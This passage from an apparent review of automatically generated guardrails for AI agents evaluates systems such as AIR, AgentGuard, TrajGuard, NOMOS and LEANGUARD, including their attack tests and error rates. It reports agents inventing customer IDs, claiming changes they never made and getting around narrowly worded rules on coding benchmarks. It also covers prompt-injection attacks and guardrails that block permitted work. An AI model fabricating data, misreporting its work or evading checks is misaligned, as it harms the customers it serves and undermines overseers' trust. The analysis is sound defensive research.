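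|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household robot | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web browser | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine guardrails were enough for 54 coding incidents, so each one must have covered several tasks, which is good evidence that the rules were more general than a list of individual commands. But the agent had already attempted every task in the first round, and AIR kept adjusting its rules to the failures that remained. The fall to zero incidents shows that a small set of rules can be fitted to 100 known tasks, but it doesn't show how many incidents those rules would prevent on new tasks.

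It also doesn't show how much useful work the rules would stop. All the sampled tasks were risky, so a guardrail that blocked every plan would have done even better.

The harmless tasks only partly fill this gap. For the robot, Xiao and colleagues chose 50 that closely resembled the dangerous ones, such as putting a potato in the microwave instead of a fork, which is a sensible way to find overly broad rules. AIR flagged none of them, but with only 50 tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. AIR also flagged none of the browser agent's 35 harmless tasks, but that agent completed only eight of them. Xiao and colleagues attribute the 27 failures to the agent's limited ability with web pages. An agent that gets stuck early may never reach the step that an overly broad rule would block.

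These tests counted tasks that AIR mistook for incidents, so they tested the incident rules. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether the generated guardrails were active at the time. They tested no harmless tasks with the coding agent, which had the rule against copying system files. That rule may well block backups and bug reports, but the experiment could not have shown this.

### Asking the agent to find its own dangerous workflows

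AIR needs something to go wrong first, whereas Chen and Cong (2025) tried to find failures before an agent goes into use. Their system, *AgentGuard*, is unrelated to Dai and Wang's system of the same name. Chen and Cong's system relies on the agent's orchestrator, the language model that selects and combines the agent's tools. The orchestrator already has information about what the tools do and permission to use them, so they reasoned that it was well placed to identify how the tools could cause harm.

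AgentGuard (2025) works in four stages. The orchestrator lists combinations of tool calls that would be unsafe, including ones in which each call looks harmless alone. For each combination, it writes a test that carries out the calls in a controlled environment and checks for the harmful result, such as an overwritten file in a protected folder. If the harm occurs, a model writes a constraint against it. AgentGuard then applies the constraint and reruns the test to see whether the harm still occurs.

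The constraints are rules for SELinux, a security system built into Linux. SELinux labels every file and program, and its rules determine which programs may use which files. The operating system enforces the rules, so a constraint that works will hold even if the agent has been tricked. This is an advantage over AIR, where the model being restrained also decides whether a restriction applies.

Chen and Cong built the system during a hackathon and tested it only on the coding agent Aider with GPT-4o. The model usually wrote working tests, although it sometimes invented workflows with tools that Aider did not have. It was much worse at writing constraints. It often produced rules for a label such as `sensitive_t` without creating the label or attaching it to any files, so the rules could not be applied. Error messages and explicit instructions helped little. Chen and Cong report that "only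 a very few" of many generated rules worked, but give no numbers. A newer model might do better, but their experiment shows only that the whole process can work at least occasionally.

A constraint that passes the final stage might still be far too broad. Suppose the dangerous workflow reads a password file and sends its contents to a website. A rule that cuts off all network access would prevent the harm and pass, but the agent could no longer download a software library. Chen and Cong did not run any harmless tasks with the constraints in place. Adding a few harmless tasks to the final stage would be a simple improvement, because the system already applies each constraint and reruns a test.

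### Scoring actions by their resemblance to past attacks

A guardrail can also learn from attack tests without turning them into a fixed condition. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) red-teamed their own system, attacking it with prompt injections to find its weaknesses. Their defence, TrajGuard, keeps summaries of the runs in which the agent got far towards the attacker's goal. Each summary includes the circumstances and the sequence of actions.

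A second language model uses this memory to check new runs at two points. When a tool returns outside content, the model scores how strongly the content seems to be redirecting the agent. Before a tool call runs, the model also scores the proposed action:

$$r_a = f_a(u, H_t, a_t, m),$$

where $u$ is the user's task, $H_t$ the recent history of the run, $a_t$ the proposed action and $m$ the memory of past attacks. Both scores run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 or more ends the run, while one between 0.35 and 0.75 is recorded without stopping anything.

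With this approach, nobody has to decide in advance how broad a rule should be. No written rule forbids copying files or sending messages, and the model can weigh each action against what the user asked for. But the model then has to decide how broadly to block for every action, and nobody can inspect that decision beforehand the way they could inspect AIR's rule.

Zhu and Yang tested TrajGuard in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks. The small model Qwen3-4B ran the agent, and the larger Qwen3.5-9B did the scoring. The table compares TrajGuard with a reminder in the prompt and a detector that looks for injected instructions. The attack figures are for the strongest attack method, and the completion figures come from runs without attacks.

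| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 54.0% |
| Prompt reminder | 31.9% | 42.8% |
| Injection detector | 6.4% | 27.8% |
| TrajGuard | 0.0% | 52.7% |

The comparison with the detector is the most impressive part. Both prevented most attacks, but the detector cost the agent almost half of its ordinary work and TrajGuard cost it 1.3 percentage points. TrajGuard also held the success of every other attack method to 0.1% or less, although its memory came only from the strongest one. (Elsewhere Zhu and Yang give 30.8% as the same agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks, without explaining the difference from 54.0%, so the figures in the table are useful mainly for comparison with each other.)

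The test attacks weren't very new, however. Zhu and Yang paired each ordinary task with each attacker's goal, used 559 of the pairs to build the memory and tested on the other 141. In the Slack setting, 16 tasks and 5 goals gave 80 pairs, 16 of them for testing. Almost every goal in the test must therefore have appeared in the memory with a different task. *AgentRedBench* (2026) describes a stricter test of a guard trained on red-team runs that included no attacks through Slack, Salesforce or two other services used for testing. That guard flagged none of 110 realistic harmless data reads, although these resembled the harmless examples in its training.

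A more basic problem is that Zhu and Yang never tested the scoring model without its memory. They tried each of the two checks alone and found that the check on outside content was enough to stop all the attacks. They also moved the blocking threshold from 0.55 to 0.95, with no change in successful attacks or completed tasks. Neither experiment shows whether the stored attacks contributed anything. In the one blocked run they describe in detail, the scoring model gave four reasons, and only one was a match with the memory. The other three were that the content tried to override the user's instructions, diverted the agent from its task and told it to send private data outside. A capable model could probably detect those three without having seen an earlier attack.

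Zhu and Yang measured task completion only without attacks, so the small loss of ordinary work in their figures also excludes tasks that TrajGuard stops during an attack. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains an injected instruction to send money elsewhere. TrajGuard ends the run, so the attacker gets nothing, but the bill remains unpaid. An attacker who knew this could disrupt an office by planting suspicious text in its documents. Zhu and Yang leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

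### A commercial version

Companies can already buy guardrails generated from attack tests. Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails* describes a product in which a language model writes policies against attacks that succeeded on a customer's AI application. Another model then checks incoming requests against the policies. Customers can edit or delete a policy, and regenerate the set after further attack tests. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo and planned to add its technology to OpenAI's platform for workplace agents.

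The product has to make the same choice about breadth as AIR. In one example from an earlier version of Promptfoo's documentation, a model merges three policies against particular kinds of role-play into one that blocks attempts to make the assistant adopt another persona "to circumvent safety guidelines". Without that phrase, the policy would also block a manager who asks the assistant to play an angry customer for staff training, but including it means the checking model has to guess why someone wants the role-play.

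The same documentation described the false positive rate as "minimal", on the grounds that the guardrail only reacts to patterns similar to known weaknesses. The vendor gave no measurements to support this claim, and no independent test appears to have been published. The reasoning is also weak, since legitimate requests that resemble attacks are the ones a guardrail is likely to block by mistake. The current documentation advises customers with many false positives to look for "overly broad rules" among the generated policies.

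The product leaves a larger gap for agents because it generates policies only for the text that enters and leaves an application. Customers must write policies for tool calls themselves. The generated policies would therefore miss a failure like the airline agent's unverified flight change.

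## Generated programs that check each action

Promptfoo's customers have to write their own policies for tool calls, but a language model can also write them, as programs that check each call before it runs. A program returns the same result whenever it receives the same call and the same facts, whereas the effect of AIR's rules depends on how the agent interprets them. People can also test a program, run it on old traces or prove theorems about it.

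Models have written very accurate checks for games, where the environment reports every illegal move. Checks for written policies are harder to write because the model has to turn ordinary sentences into exact conditions. Tests and proofs catch many of the resulting errors, but a program can pass both and still enforce the wrong rule.

### Learning legal moves from a game

In a chess competition between language models, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. Lou and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the same model write code to prevent illegal moves. One function, `is_legal_action()`, takes a description of the board and a proposed move, and returns true if the move is legal and false if it isn't. The other, `propose_action()`, takes the board description and returns a move.

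In a match, the language model chooses a move and `is_legal_action()` checks it. If the function returns false, the model tries again with a warning in its prompt that the last move was illegal. In training, the code plays by itself in ten copies of the game at once. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the code makes an illegal move or crashes. The system collects up to five failed steps with their error messages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrites the code to fix the errors.

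Lou and colleagues keep every version of the program in a tree, because rewriting only the newest one could fail if its basic approach is wrong. Each rewrite branches off from the version it came from, and each version is scored by the share of its moves that were legal. Thompson sampling chooses which version to rewrite next. It draws a random number for each version from a range that depends on that version's record, then picks the version with the highest number. Versions with a high share of legal moves are chosen most often, but a weaker one that the model has rarely tried to improve is still chosen sometimes. Training stops when a version reaches 100% legal moves or time runs out.

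They tried this on 145 one-player and two-player text games, including chess, Sudoku and Minesweeper, after removing any list of available moves from the game's output. In new test runs, every move was legal in every game. Training took an average of 14.5 rounds for the 32 games they also used for matches. Chess needed 64 rounds, and a small-board version of the game Breakthrough needed 136.

The checks also improved the model's play. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with its checking code won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. In 16 one-player games, the checking code raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro.

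About two-thirds of the one-player gain came from two puzzles, PegJump and RushHour, in which 32% and 18% of Flash's moves had been illegal. In the fifteen puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, the share of legal moves rose from 85% to 97%, but the reward rose only from 0.107 to 0.162, because knowing which tiles can move isn't enough to solve the puzzle. Some of the average gain may also be luck, because each one-player result comes from only 20 matches. In Secretary, Flash made no illegal moves with or without the code, yet its reward rose from 0.550 to 0.650.

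### What the legality score cannot detect

Flash made no illegal moves in the test runs, but in matches it made some in seven of the 16 one-player games. In the fifteen puzzle, 3.4% of its moves were illegal. A likely reason is that the code chose its own moves in training, while in a match the language model can suggest moves that the code would never have proposed.

The training method also has a blind spot for false blocks. Lou and colleagues specify what the system should rewrite after an illegal move, but not what it should do when the code rejects a legal one:

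| | The game would accept the move | The game rejects the move |
|---|---|---|
| **`is_legal_action()` returns true** | Correct, so no rewrite needed | Rewrite both functions |
| **`is_legal_action()` returns false** | False block, with no rewrite specified | Rewrite `propose_action()` |

Suppose the chess code wrongly rejects castling. Whenever the model tries to castle, it gets a warning and plays some other legal move. The code's score stays at 100%, but the agent has permanently lost a useful move. This loss would show up only in the match results, where other influences could hide it. In the game Bandit, for example, almost all of Flash's moves were already legal, yet its reward fell from 0.398 to 0.208 with the code. False blocks could explain this fall, but it could also be due to chance, since there were only 20 matches.

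In a game, the system could easily close this gap by submitting some of the moves that the code rejects and seeing whether the game accepts them. Testing a blocked bank transfer this way would be risky, because the transfer might go through.

Another remedy is to include the game's reward in the score. Lou and colleagues did this in a further experiment, in which the code plays one-player games without any language model. A version scores

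$$H = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it makes an illegal move}\\ 0.5 + 0.5\,r & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward, from 0 to 1. Code that avoided illegal moves by giving up good ones would now score worse. The resulting programs made only legal moves and earned 0.870 on average, slightly more than the 0.844 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. These programs replace the agent instead of guarding it, but a guardrail generator could use the same kind of score if its tasks had an automatic measure of useful work.

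A game also rejects an illegal move immediately and without harm, but many agent failures produce no error message. For example, *τ-bench* leaves some of its airline rules unenforced, so an agent can break them without getting an error. On the successor benchmark, *τ²-bench*, *NOMOS* found that 66.3% of data-changing calls by an unguarded airline agent broke the written policy.

### From a written policy to code

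The alternative is to generate the check from the policy itself. *NOMOS* does this, as do *VeriGuard* and Wang and colleagues, whose rule language can take rules from a model as well as from people. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, add mathematical proofs, while Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GuardAgent*, generate new code for every request. The systems divide the work between models, people and automatic checks in different ways:

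| System | What a model generates | What people prepare or check | What the system verifies before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NOMOS* | Links between policy sentences, conditions and tools | The list of conditions and the code behind them | Each rule can work with the available tools |
| Sankar and colleagues | Draft rules | Every rule, by hand | The checking program follows the formal rules exactly |
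| *VeriGuard* | A Python function for each policy | The request in ordinary language | The function satisfies a formal contract |
| Wang and colleagues | Rules and the code for their conditions | The safety requirements and three example rules | Nothing in the experiment |
| Xiang and colleagues | New code for each request | The safety rules and a set of functions | The code runs |

*NOMOS* comes from a company called Corners, which has published the rules it tested but not its software. Each rule has the form

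$$r = (\text{type},\ \text{tools},\ \text{condition},\ \text{clause}),$$

where the clause is the policy sentence behind the rule. There are two types. A prohibition blocks the listed tools while its condition is true, and a precondition blocks them until its condition is true. The difference matters if the system lacks the fact it needs, because a precondition then blocks the call and a prohibition lets it through. The facts come only from tool results and the user's own messages. An agent therefore cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed.

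The model has a fairly small role. People first write a list of conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and the code to evaluate each one. They wrote 34 for three customer-service domains. The model then reads each policy sentence and chooses a condition and the tools it should apply to. It does this five times, and the system keeps the majority choices. This saves less labour than one might expect from the phrase "automatic compilation", but it also leaves the model fewer ways to go wrong.

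Even so, many of its rules could not work. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. Because the rule also blocked the two customer-lookup tools that perform the authentication, the agent could never use any tool.

Simple checks against the list of tools are enough to find such a deadlock. They also find rules that require the customer's approval before a harmless lookup or depend on an argument the tool does not have. They repaired or rejected 36.7% of the 79 draft rules for the airline and 13.2% of the 53 for the shop. *NOMOS* then merged duplicates and dropped choices without a majority, which left ten airline rules and five shop rules.

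In a separate experiment without the checks, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five shop rules could not work. These tests used Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model that companies can run on their own machines. A much more capable commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better model alone may not solve the problem.

### Replaying old runs before deployment

A rule can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. *NOMOS* therefore replays recorded runs of an agent without a guardrail. For each rule and tool, it counts how often the rule would have blocked a call in a successful run.

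In one case, a phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model chose a condition that blocks a tool *while* a bill is overdue, which makes sense for the tool that restores a customer's line but is backwards for payment requests. In the replay, the rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs and none of the 44 calls to restore a line. The designers could therefore remove the rule from the payment tool and keep it on the line-restoring tool.

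This is the kind of test that Dai and Wang don't report for their draft rules, and that might have exposed AIR's rule against copying system files. When the rules are code, it needs no new runs and no language model. But the replay has several limits:

- It can only find rules that block too much. A rule that never blocks anything passes perfectly.
- It flags a rule only if it blocks at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs, so it misses rules that are wrong in just some circumstances.
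- It needs enough recorded calls. One airline tool had none in successful runs, and another had only six, of which the rules blocked five without reaching the 90% line.
- A successful run may itself contain violations, so some of the blocks that it counts against a rule may be correct.

The replay also can't show how the agent would respond to a block, so *NOMOS* ran the agent again with the rules in place. The table covers 250 airline runs and 456 shop runs in each condition, all with Gemma 4 26B as the agent. It reports violations as a share of the calls that changed data. *NOMOS* identified violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, so that the generated rules weren't judged by their own standard.

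| | Airline, no guardrail | Airline, with rules | Shop, no guardrail | Shop, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Runs that finished the task | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Safe success rate | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The airline result is strong. With the rules, the share of runs that finished safely rose by 15 percentage points, so the agent did not simply do less when its changes fell from 353 to 116. The shop result depends on whether the policy requires a new confirmation for each change, as the hand-written rules do, because most of the original violations were changes without the customer's confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the safe success rate rises by only 0.7 percentage points.

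The generated airline rules also did at least as well as 16 hand-written rules, with which the agent finished 42.8% of its tasks. This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because people had prepared the conditions for both sets.

### What a proof establishes

Sankar and colleagues write their rules in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. A language model drafts the rules from the policies for *τ²-bench*'s shop, airline and phone company, and the researchers correct the drafts by hand. The result is 45 rules for 43 tools. For a proposed call with context $c$, meaning the call's arguments, the current data and the history of the run, the program decides as follows:

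$$\text{allow}(c) \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c)\ \land\ \bigwedge_{q} q(c)\ \land\ \bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c)\ \land\ \text{no errors}(c).$$

A call is allowed only if at least one permit $p$ holds, every requirement $q$ holds, and no prohibition $f$ holds. Missing or malformed data blocks the call even when the rule being checked is a prohibition, a case in which *NOMOS* would allow the call.

Sankar and colleagues prove that the running program returns "allow" exactly when the formal rules permit the call. The proof covers every policy in their rule language and every possible history, so no further proof is needed while the agent is working. It assumes that every important call passes through the program and that the program receives correct data.

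They tested the rules with five Qwen models of different sizes, using 278 runs per model in each condition:

| | No guardrail | Rules that only block | Rules that block and explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed data | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that finished the task | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs in which a judge model found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros are weak evidence of safety in the wider sense, because the same formal rules define what is forbidden and block it. Any other number would mean that the software had failed to enforce its own rules. The bottom row is a more independent measure, because the judge model compared each run with the original policy. It is still rough, because the judge was the largest of the five models under test and sometimes overlooked evidence.

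Sankar and colleagues examined the runs that the judge still flagged. The judge was wrong about some of them. Others involved policy requirements that the formal rules left out, and others had errors in the record of the customer's consent. A separate language model creates this record from the conversation. If it wrongly records a "yes", the program will correctly follow its rules and allow a change that the customer never approved.

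*VeriGuard* has a similar weak point, because a model extracts the values that its generated function checks. The function must satisfy a formal contract, which states what must be true of the result if certain conditions hold at the start. According to *NOMOS*, an automatic verifier looks for cases that break the contract, and the system revises the code until the proof succeeds.

Everything then depends on the contract. Take the ban on sending email outside a company whose addresses end in `@example.com`. Suppose the contract says that the function may allow a message only if the address ends in `example.com`, without the @ sign. A function that does exactly this will pass, and so will a message to `mallory@notexample.com`. The verifier would have found any difference between the function and the contract, but here there isn't one. (This example is invented. *NOMOS* did not test *VeriGuard*,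 which has released no code and shares no benchmark with it.)

A guardrail with a correct proof can also stop most useful work. Sankar and colleagues ran a second experiment on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with rules that let agents read data but not change it. The program followed these rules perfectly. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

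### Generated code without a proof

Wang and colleagues gave the model more freedom by having OpenAI's o1, a leading model in early 2025, write both the rules and the code that checks the rules' conditions. For a coding agent and a simulated household robot, they gave o1 a tenth of the dangerous tasks as examples and tested its rules on the rest.

The coding rules stopped 87% of the dangerous code. Some of the failures came from rules that followed the examples too closely. For instance, a rule to protect important system files covered only the files named in the examples. For self-driving cars, where o1 had no examples, its rules prevented lawbreaking in five of eight scenarios. One rule made the car brake abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, while the hand-written version adjusted the car's following distance.

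For the robot, Wang and colleagues give 95.56% both as the share of dangerous tasks that the rules stopped (recall) and as the share of stopped tasks that were dangerous (precision). Only the second meaning fits, because they separately report a recall of 70.96%. If so, the rules missed almost three in ten dangerous tasks.

One of the robot's requirements was "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", and o1 generated a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Wang and colleagues call such rules too rigid and recommend more precise requirements. The rule is arguably a faithful translation, since the requirement prohibits pouring liquids. Its writer probably had pouring onto laptops in mind, but the requirement doesn't mention them. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on safe tasks only for their hand-written rules, which reduced the share that the robot completed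 from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Xiang and colleagues have a model translate the safety rules into code again for every request. The model first retrieves similar past cases and makes a plan, then writes code that checks the agent's proposed action against the rules. The action goes ahead only if it passes. This method correctly judged whether the user's role allowed access to the necessary data for more than 98% of 316 questions to a hospital agent. It was right on more than 83% of 200 website tasks with rules such as "no car rental without a driving licence".

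The advantage is flexibility, since a new rule takes effect as soon as somebody writes it down. But nobody can review the code in advance, and each request needs further calls to a language model. Mistakes are also harder to track down, because code written for a single request may be wrong once and right on the next attempt, whereas a faulty fixed rule fails the same way until somebody corrects it. Xiang and colleagues report that the protected agents' performance did not suffer. A wrong refusal would still block a real user's legitimate request, and an accuracy of 83% on the website tasks implies around 30 wrong decisions, including missed violations.

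### The right proof of the wrong rule

All of these systems depend on a step that no proof covers:

$$\text{policy in words} \xrightarrow{\ \text{translation}\ } \text{formal rule} \xrightarrow{\ \text{proof}\ } \text{running program}.$$

The proof shows that the program follows the formal rule. If the phone company's backwards rule were written in Lean, the program would provably block payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't catch errors or omissions in drafting the rules, so they review the rules by hand.

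*NOMOS* gives unusually detailed examples of these errors, because it publishes each rule next to the sentence it came from:

| What the policy says | What the generated rules do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment | Block payment requests while a bill is overdue | Almost every proper request fails |
| Basic economy flights cannot be modified, though the cabin can be upgraded | Block every use of the tool that changes flights or cabins | Customers cannot get a permitted upgrade |
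| Create only those calendar events that the user requested | Allow an event if the user requested any change at all | An attacker's event enters the calendar |
| Send refunds to the original payment method or a gift card | Nothing, because the model produced no rule | The agent can refund to another card |

The replay caught only the backwards payment rule. The cabin rule blocked too few calls to reach the 90% threshold, and the replay cannot detect errors that let calls through, such as the calendar and refund errors. In the shop, 21 of the 40 violations that still got through broke one of two policy sentences for which the model had produced no rule.

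The person who wrote the 16 reference rules also made the cabin error. The reference rules would have blocked all 228 airline calls that the generated rules would have blocked, so those blocks looked perfectly accurate. The mistake emerged only when Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared blocked calls with the full policy. That check was unreliable too, since the model misjudged many other calls and the researchers had to settle the disputes from the transcripts.

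Fixing a translation error can also reveal how much a rule interferes with ordinary tasks. One rule for an office agent on Slack was supposed to block messages to recipients the user had not named. It looked for an argument called `recipient`, which several of Slack's tools don't have, so it never blocked anything for those tools. Attacks succeeded in 14.3% of cases, and the agent completed 57.1% of its ordinary tasks. After an automatic repair made the rule work, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.3% of its ordinary tasks. Many of the ordinary tasks involved channels or links the agent had to find by reading messages, and the repaired rule could not distinguish these from an attacker's.

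It is hard to say how often models make translation errors in general. A 2026 systematic review reports that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language kept their original meaning. A planning language describes a problem formally enough for a program to search for a solution.

Tool rules are probably easier to generate than planning problems. A planning problem has to state the starting situation and the goal completely, and one wrong detail changes the problem. A tool rule is often a single condition, and in *NOMOS* the model only has to choose that condition from a list. People can also correct the rules before use.

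But a policy contains many rules, and the errors add up. If each rule has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\% \text{ for ten rules, and } 0.95^{45} \approx 10\% \text{ for 45 rules.}$$

The 95% planning figure is an assumption, and it may be too high. *NOMOS* generated 11 rules for three office and travel settings. Its automatic repair deliberately made three of them broader than the policy, and in three other places a rule did not match the policy sentence it came from. An inexact rule can still be useful, as the fall in airline violations shows. The 95% is therefore a poor estimate of how well a guardrail will work, but it is a good reason not to assume that a rule matches its source.

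Tests can help if they don't depend on the model's own reading of the policy. *NOMOS* describes a system by Zwerdling and colleagues that rewrites its code until it passes tests, which a model also derives from the policy. A model that takes "basic economy flights cannot be modified" to forbid cabin upgrades could make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. Zwerdling and colleagues also score the code on 61 hand-written tests, and a test with a permitted cabin upgrade would expose this error. But someone has to think of including that test, and whoever wrote the reference rules did not.

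## Telling removed failures from relocated ones

Even a rule that matches its policy exactly may not make the agent safer. A count of blocked calls doesn't show what the agent does next, so to find out whether a guardrail removed a failure, researchers have to follow the whole task and compare it with what the agent does without the guardrail.

The most direct attempt to tell removed failures from relocated ones tested enforced guardrails on *τ-bench*. The published numbers suggest that the guardrail never covered the most common violation. This explains the results more simply than a later review's interpretation that blocked agents find other unsafe routes. Benchmarks for coding agents offer cleaner tests. In several of them, guardrails prevented most of the cheating that researchers could detect, although some agents got around narrowly worded rules.

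### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the airline's agent often changes flights without identifying the customer, and the airline adds a check to the tool that changes flights.

| Outcome | What the agent does with the check in place | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Identifies the customer, then changes the flight | The right flight in the database and no violation of any kind |
| Replaced by another violation | Cancels the reservation and books a new one, still without identifying anybody | A violation that is more common with the check than without it |
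| Turned into lost work | Refuses the change, although the customer could have proved their identity | Permitted tasks that the agent finishes only without the check |
| Untouched | Passes the check with a customer ID that it made up, as it did before | The same violation at about the same rate in both conditions |

Replacement and lost work are both forms of relocation. Replacement is easy to confuse with an untouched failure, because a single run with a made-up customer ID doesn't show whether the agent was already making up IDs before the airline added the check. An evaluator therefore needs to run the same tasks several times with the guardrail and several times without it, and count each type of violation separately. Dai and Wang's task table lacks these separate counts.

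To detect lost work, the evaluator has to check the final state of the database rather than rely on the agent's closing message, since an agent can report a change it never made.

The auditor who counts violations should also be independent of the guardrail. Otherwise the count can be zero by construction, as in Sankar and colleagues' experiment. But both still need to use the same definition of what is forbidden. If the guardrail stops unconfirmed changes and the auditor looks for made-up IDs, the guardrail can appear useless even when it works perfectly.

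The success rates used for whole runs follow from two yes-or-no facts about each run. Let $R_i$ be 1 if run $i$ ends in the correct final state, and let $V_i$ be 1 if it contains at least one violation. Over $n$ runs, the total, safe and unsafe success rates are

$$
\text{SR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i, \qquad
\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(1-V_i), \qquad
\text{USR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_iV_i .
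$$

It follows that SR = SSR + USR. Any fall in unsafe success must therefore equal the rise in safe success plus the fall in total success:

$$-\Delta\text{USR} = \Delta\text{SSR} - \Delta\text{SR}.$$

In the airline results from *NOMOS*, unsafe success fell from 6.8% to zero while total success rose. This is a good outcome because the guardrail can't simply have turned violations into failed tasks.

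$V_i$ is 1 whichever rule the agent broke, so the unsafe success rate doesn't change when one violation replaces another. The rate also leaves out violations in failed runs, so it goes down if an agent breaks rules as often as before but fails more tasks.

### A test of two verifiers

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used these rates to test two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and shop tasks of *τ-bench*. Each model was tested in three designs. In the first, there was no verifier and the model's tool calls ran immediately. In the other two, the same model served as a planner that chose the next step, an actor that proposed a tool call, and a verifier that approved or rejected it. One of these designs used a general verifier, which applied common-sense checks, and the other used a policy verifier, which also received hand-written rules for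 the airline or the shop.

After a rejection, the actor saw the verifier's reason and could try again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went ahead anyway. The experiment had 2,970 runs across 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks, with three repetitions.

A script then searched the log of each run for three kinds of violation:

- changing data before identifying the customer;
- making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit agreement;
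- using invented information, such as a made-up customer ID.

Sah and colleagues cross-checked the script's labels with GPT-OSS-20B, which was also one of the models under test.

The table gives total success in percent, with safe and unsafe success in brackets. Small differences in the sums come from rounding.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
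| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 (0.0 + 22.7) | 25.3 (0.7 + 24.7) | 23.3 (0.0 + 23.3) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 (0.0 + 21.2) | 20.0 (0.0 + 20.0) | 21.5 (0.6 + 20.9) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 (0.7 + 28.0) | 26.0 (5.3 + 20.7) | 25.3 (4.7 + 20.7) |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 (2.6 + 2.3) | 5.5 (4.4 + 1.2) | 5.5 (2.9 + 2.6) |

The clearest change is for GLM on the airline tasks. Without a verifier, 43 of its 150 runs succeeded, only one of them safely. With the policy verifier, 38 succeeded, seven of them safely. Unsafe successes therefore fell from 42 to 31, while safe successes rose by six and failures by five. On these figures, slightly more than half of the reduction in unsafe successes was a real improvement, and the rest came from completing fewer tasks.

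Even this result is uncertain. Unsafe success went from 28.0 ± 3.5 to 20.7 ± 3.1, safe success from 0.7 ± 1.2 to 4.7 ± 3.1, and total success from 28.7 ± 4.2 to 25.3 ± 1.2. Sah and colleagues label these margins as standard errors, but they look like standard deviations across the three repetitions. For example, repetitions with 0%, 0% and 2% safe success would give exactly 0.7 ± 1.2. If so, chance could barely explain the fall in unsafe success but could well explain the other two changes. If the margins are standard errors, chance could explain all three.

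The changes are also net figures. Sah and colleagues don't compare the designs task by task, so more tasks may have changed in both directions than the totals show. Giving the verifier the written rules made no visible difference, since the general verifier and the policy verifier both had eight safe successes and 31 unsafe ones.

In the shop, GPT-OSS's unsafe successes fell only from 73 to 72 out of 345 runs, and its safe successes rose only from zero to two. Yet Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the model's non-compliant proposals there.

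With its added roles, the policy verifier's design used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process and providers charge for) as the unguarded agent. GLM's average on the airline tasks rose from 58,300 tokens per run to 128,700, and the longest 5% of its runs with the policy verifier used about 335,000 or more. GPT-OSS's average in the shop rose from 32,100 to 83,300. Part of the increase came from the planner, which the unguarded agent didn't have. The planner could also explain some of GLM's improvement. A design with a planner but no verifier would have separated the planner's effects from the verifier's.

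### What the verifier and the auditor counted

All of GPT-OSS's recorded violations in the shop were of one type. The audit found invented information in 93.7% of its runs, and no runs with a missing identity check or missing consent. (Sah and colleagues sometimes describe 93.7% as a share of unsafe successes or of violations. Only a share of all runs fits with the zeros for the other two types.)

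In one such run they describe, a customer wants to change a delivery address but is reluctant to share personal information. The agent looks up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, finds an account, and completes the task with a full score. This run had no verifier, but the policy verifier would probably have allowed the lookup too. Under its instructions, tools for finding a customer's ID "MUST be APPROVED", since the agent can't identify anyone without them. This rule is a sensible precaution against the kind of deadlock found in *NOMOS*, but it makes approval depend on which tool the agent is using, not on where the name and postcode came from.

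So the verifier was instructed to approve a kind of call that the auditor counted as a violation. Sah and colleagues don't break the violations down by design, so their results don't show directly whether invented information became more or less common with a verifier. For GPT-OSS in the shop, however, the total is high enough to set a minimum rate for each design. About 970 of the model's 1,035 shop runs (345 per design) contained invented information, which leaves about 65 without any. Even if all 65 belonged to a single design, about 280 of its 345 runs (81%) would still have contained invented information.

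This violation was therefore common both with and without a verifier. Its rate could still have changed by up to 19 percentage points in either direction, but most of the violations remained.

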